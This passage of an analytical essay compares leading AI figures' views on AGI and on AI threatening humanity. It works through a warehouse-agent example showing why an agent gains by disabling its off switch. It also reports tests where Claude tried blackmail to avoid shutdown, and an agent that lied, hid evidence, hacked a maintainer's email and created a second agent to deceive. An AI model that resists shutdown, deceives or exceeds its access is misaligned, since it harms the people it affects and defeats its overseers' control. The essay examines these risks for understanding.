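The same agents do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use, and the staff judged none of them useful. Faisal reports that METR did rate Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Choosing a promising research direction calls for the same kind of judgment, so this weakness matters a good deal for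 whether AI can take over research.

### The other five answers in December 2026

Huang's answer is too vague to be proved wrong, because he has never said what an AI would have to fail at for him to withdraw it, though he may well be right that the technology is useful enough to transform industries. In September 2026 he responded to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra by writing on X that "AGI has arrived", as Duprey (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. This conflicts with his November 2025 answer that it was already there. It was also his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with another 400,000 to come, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

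Dally's answer was mainly about what engineers should aim for, which later events can't prove wrong. His doubt about creativity is easier to check. Kahn reported that by January 2026 AI systems had begun to tackle conjectures that nobody had proved, unlike olympiad problems, which have known solutions. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that to match people an AI would also have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he considered "much harder".

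Li was right that machines had overtaken people in some respects, but that was already true when she said it. She gave no date or test for her prediction that other parts of machine intelligence will never be like ours. Her remark about rudimentary spatial tests is more useful, because researchers can repeat the tests on each new model. If a model passed them, her example would no longer hold, though the model might still perceive space quite differently from a person.

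Hinton's forecast has nineteen years left to run and is untested. It is more precise than most of the others, but he did not say who would judge the debates, or whether the machine would have to be right or merely persuasive. METR's November results are weak evidence that he was sensible to allow time. Models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a debater who always wins presumably needs to recognise a good argument.

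LeCun's prediction of a new paradigm also can't be tested yet, because his window runs from 2030 to 2035, and "longer than we think" can't be proved wrong without a number. In Seoul in October 2026 he again said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of a Korea Herald story. He said there were still no robots that could do a task without training for it and no fully self-driving (level-five) cars, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. LLMs, he said, were excellent at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences.

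That explanation fits what has happened, but it would be more convincing if he had said in advance which tasks were predictable enough for LLMs to master. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different horizons and often on weaker data, which suggests that low ability today need not mean slow progress. Robots and cars are a clearer test of LeCun's view. If a developer builds a level-five car or a general household robot by extending today's LLMs, LeCun will have been wrong about what LLMs can do.

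## Why do they disagree about whether AI could threaten humanity?

Hinton and Bengio think that AI could escape human control even if nobody means any harm. Their argument rests on four claims:

- AI will become far more capable than people.
- It will pursue goals that people don't fully control.
- Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown and gain influence.
- Competition weakens the precautions that might keep it under control.

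LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, so on the first claim he disagrees mainly about when and how this will happen. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems are not smart enough to control humanity. He added that, because progress is gradual, a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take over. Gradual progress would help by letting people learn from small failures, but if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, there may never be an obvious moment to stop.

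### Goals that people don't fully control

Developers train an LLM towards a goal because they can't write the goal into it as a line of code. They often do this by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model to earn higher ratings. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop this method, gave a series of lectures named after Hinton in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton said there that getting answers people like is not the same as ensuring a system "is pursuing goals we intended". A model that has learned to help its raters will usually give the same answers as one that has learned to please them, but the two will differ when a misleading answer would get a better rating.

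LeCun sees this as a problem with LLMs, not with AI in general. In 2023 he accused some technology leaders of assuming that superhuman AI "will have all the characteristics of current LLMs", VentureBeat reported. If he is right about the architecture, the faults of today's models are weak evidence about later ones. He also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. That is less reassuring, because fine-tuning is more of the training that Hinton distrusts.

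### An agent with an off switch

In August 2025 Hinton told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Egan reported the speech for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. A very simple agent illustrates the reasoning.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish counting the stock in a warehouse. If it stays on, it will succeed with probability p. There is a chance q that the operator will switch it off first. The agent could disable the switch, with a chance c that this goes wrong and ruins the job. Its chances of finishing are then

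(1 − q)p if it leaves the switch alone, and
(1 − c)p if it disables the switch.

Disabling the switch is better whenever c is smaller than q. With p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and c = 0.02, disabling the switch raises the chance of success from 81% to about 88%. The agent has no fear of death, and the result is the same for any job. Money, passwords or extra computers are worth acquiring for a similar reason, if they raise p.

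The argument works only if the agent knows about the switch, can interfere with it and cares only about the result. A designer could change the last condition by subtracting a penalty L from the agent's score for interfering. The agent would then leave the switch alone as long as L was greater than (q − c)p, which is 0.072 in this example. But the penalty has to cover every kind of interference, including kinds the designer didn't think of, such as persuading the operator to go home early.

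When LeCun objected in 2023 to projecting human nature onto machines, he assumed that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He is right that the two are separate, and Hinton agrees, saying in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. LeCun concludes that a very intelligent machine need not be dangerous, while Hinton concludes that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine safe. LeCun's point about human nature doesn't answer the argument about the warehouse agent, which has no wish to dominate anyone either. To answer it, he needs a way to build agents that would leave the switch alone.

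### What models do when people are in the way

Some recent models have behaved rather like the warehouse agent. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in tests, Anthropic's Claude sometimes tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to prevent its shutdown. Egan describes a case in which a model had learned of an engineer's affair from an email. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Bengio on experiments in which a model that had to choose between its given goals and a person's life might choose the goals.

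The researchers designed these situations to create a stark conflict, so they are poor evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Christiano's example from 2026 is more worrying because the agent's actions affected people outside the test. According to his account, as relayed by Field, Britain's AI Security Institute gave a Claude agent a challenge, and the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete it. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, hid the evidence, hacked the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

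Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It seems to have treated the maintainer as an obstacle to its task, as one would expect from the warehouse example. The episode doesn't show that the agent had any lasting ambition, or that it could have resisted a serious attempt to stop it.

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the year's incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run agents. This is a good explanation of how the agents got out, and better sandboxes would prevent many such incidents. But it doesn't explain why an agent would exploit a leak. If later systems are better than their designers at finding holes, as Hinton expects, sandboxes will be least reliable for the most capable systems, which most need containing. The headline of Forlini (2026) is *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about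 human extinction*.

### Mothers, guardrails and dignity

Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that companies were wrong to try to keep humans "dominant" over "submissive" AI systems. "That's not going to work," he said, because the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around the controls. He thought AI might manipulate adults as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than they were. He said the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

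LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn*. LeCun calls his own version objective-driven AI. Its architecture would let a machine take only actions that serve objectives people have given it and that respect a set of guardrails. The two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. There would also be many simple ones, such as not running people over or, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

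This is LeCun's best answer to the warehouse problem. This kind of agent would plan with a world model, but discard any action that breaks a guardrail before choosing among the rest. It would never weigh the benefits of disabling its switch, so nobody would have to find the right penalty for doing so. But each guardrail depends on accurate predictions, and world models are still brittle. It also depends on a good definition of what it forbids. A robot can measure its distance from a person much more easily than it can tell whether it is being submissive, or whom it should submit to when people disagree.

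Hinton and LeCun agree that engineers must deliberately build an AI's motives into it. But LeCun was wrong to call Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants machines to be submissive, while Hinton made his proposal because he thinks submission will fail.

Li objected the next day at the same conference. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said of her longtime friend's proposal, and called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency". She said no one should give up their dignity, whether by choice or because they are asked to.

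Li has a point about mothers, who constantly overrule their babies for the babies' own good. If superintelligent machines treated people the same way, people might survive but would no longer be in charge. But Hinton was making a claim about what is possible. If machines do become much smarter than people and can't be kept submissive, people can keep their agency only by not building such machines, which Li did not propose.

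The philosopher Paul Thagard has a different objection to the proposal. According to TechCentral.ie's summary, he argues that human maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate it, and the simulation might not last when incentives change. For safety, how a machine behaves matters more than whether it feels anything. But the worry about changing incentives is serious, and it applies equally to LeCun's empathy guardrail.

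None of this seems to have changed Hinton's or Li's mind. They discussed AI's future again at a conference in Toronto, where Hinton argued for a "maternal AI" and Li preferred to ask "what can we do with AI?", according to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*. Hinton still supported maternal AI in a December 2025 interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

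### Is AI a tool?

Li regards AI as a tool, and has said that tools have no values except human ones. On this view, the people who make and use an AI are responsible for what it does, and talk of machines taking over can distract from current harms such as deepfakes. Dally said in London that he aims to augment people, not replace them, which is consistent with this view.

Huang told a Washington audience in December 2025 that "AI is about automation" and warned against describing it as science fiction films do, according to CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He worried that frightened Americans would adopt the technology more slowly than the Chinese. That is a reason to talk about the danger carefully, but it doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

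Bengio would probably be happy if AI stayed a tool, but he objects that companies are building agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. This makes them much less like tools than programs that answer questions are. He said at Davos in 2025 that companies were putting their resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". Li is right that an agent's makers remain responsible for it, but holding them responsible afterwards wouldn't help if nobody could stop it.

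### Racing, and who should slow down

Bengio says leaders at the big AI companies share many of his concerns but believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He calls this "motivated cognition", and says he did the same as a researcher until he thought about his children's future.

Some people inside the companies have made similar complaints. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing development. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts both events, though Franzen is more afraid of what people will do to each other with AI.

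LeCun opposes a slowdown and said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But airliners became safe through compulsory certification and decades of crash investigations, and no crash could have killed everyone. The comparison supports LeCun if AI's failures stay small enough to learn from. It also supports binding standards, which competing companies are unlikely to adopt voluntarily.

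Huang wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm", not "hypothetical, theoretical harm", and compares AI to cars, which became safer as they developed (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). He prefers existing laws to new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*), and he questioned Amodei about his warnings at the White House (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). Waiting for actual harm is sensible for most products, because it spares companies rules against dangers that never appear, but it can't work when the harm is extinction.

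Even so, Huang calls safety "paramount" and says the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". In August 2026 he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. By mid-September he was saying they should go as fast as they could, regardless of anyone else. Dina (2026) pointed out this change in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

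### Is a 1% chance too much?

Bengio argues that extinction would be so catastrophic that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the future generations who would never exist.

The calculation leaves out what people would lose by delaying AI. Hinton himself expects AI to bring radical new drugs and much better cancer treatment. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. A one-year pause that reduced the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million expected lives, again leaving out future generations, so the lives saved and lost would be fairly close. A pause that halved the risk would save far more lives than it lost. Bengio's argument is therefore a strong reason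 to take precautions that work, but it isn't enough to establish which ones do.

The argument also depends on the chance being near 1%. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths, and few people would give up a transformative technology to avoid that. Nobody can measure the real figure. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Both estimates are judgments about the four claims, and expressing them as percentages doesn't make them more certain.

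Huang told CBS News in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. If that is literally true, Bengio's argument fails for the years up to 2030, but most of the period he had in mind comes later, since he said in 2025 that major risks might appear in five to ten years. For a 0% estimate to be right for that period too, at least one of the four claims would have to be almost certainly false, and calling them science fiction doesn't show which one is false.

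### Hopfield and the open letters

Hopfield, the only laureate absent from the FT conversation, is closer to Hinton and Bengio than to the others. After he and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he told a gathering at Princeton that he found recent advances in AI "very unnerving", according to FOX41 Yakima's *Nobel-winning physicist ‘unnerved’ by AI technology he helped create*. He compared AI with nuclear physics and biological engineering, two other powerful technologies he had watched develop. Global Village Space's *Godfather of AI and fellow scientist warn of future risks* quotes him as saying, "As a physicist, I'm very unnerved by something which has no control."

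Hopfield's main concern was that scientists do not understand how deep-learning systems work inside, and he and Hinton both called for research to find out. He shared Hinton's worry because people were relying on systems whose limits nobody knew. His argument did not depend on predicting that machines would seek power.

Bengio acted on this concern in March 2023 by signing an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems until developers could make them safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI statement on Nobel Prize winners*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the letter. In May he also signed the shorter statement about extinction. The pause letter was a stronger commitment, since someone can take the risk seriously and still think a pause would be useless or impossible to enforce.

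### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio now thinks there may be a technical solution. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. By January 2026 Bengio, who had felt "desperate" three years earlier, had become more optimistic "by a big margin", he told Goldman, and was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

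Developers would train a Scientist AI to understand the world, not to act in it. It would give truthful answers with honest probabilities, and would not try to please or persuade anyone. It could speed up research or act as a check on AI agents. For example, an operator could ask it how likely an agent's next step was to cause serious harm, and block the step if the probability was too high.

In the warehouse example, Bengio's plan removes the goal that gave the agent a reason to disable the switch. A system that only estimates how many boxes are on the shelves gains nothing by staying on. LeCun's design keeps the agent and its objective but restricts what the agent may do. Bengio's plan looks safer if it works, but less useful to a company that wants the boxes counted.

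Competition would remain a problem, because anyone with a very good predictor could turn it back into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal and having another program carry them out. Bengio accepts that a technical solution is not enough, and has given LawZero a board to help keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination". He also admits that few researchers who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism.

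Hinton sounded no more hopeful in November 2026. He said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He compared human oversight to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Christiano went further, saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would be in charge, and that trying to stop them would be as futile as one person trying to stop the US military.

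### What each of them stands to gain

Huang has suggested that people who warn about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and he told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Hinton has compared technology companies that resist regulation to oil companies that oppose environmental rules, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Nearly all the laureates have interests of their own.

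| Laureate | Position or interest |
|---|---|
| Huang and Dally | Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows quickly, including to Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang also wants to sell in China. |
| LeCun | His company, AMI Labs, gains if investors come to think LLMs are a dead end. |
| Li | She runs World Labs, a spatial intelligence company, and co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. |
| Bengio | LawZero's funders include the Future of Life Institute and others concerned with existential risk. |
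| Hinton | He is a retired professor and former Google executive whose public role now rests largely on his warnings. |
| Hopfield | He is a retired professor at Princeton. |

Some of these interests can give a person reason both to play down AI risk and to emphasize it. In September 2026 Nvidia released a safety platform that isolates AI agents and stops those that try to exceed their authority, so the company can now make money from the fear of rogue agents as well as from the agents. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November after a short absence, so he still speaks for the company.

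An argument isn't false because the person making it has an interest in it, though the interest can explain why they make it. LawZero's funding doesn't affect whether the warehouse agent does better by disabling its switch, and LeCun's company doesn't affect whether his guardrails would work. Interests matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word. Nvidia said its platform could have prevented an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Bengio says he is very confident that his method will work. Both are describing their own remedies, so people with no stake in the result need to test their claims.
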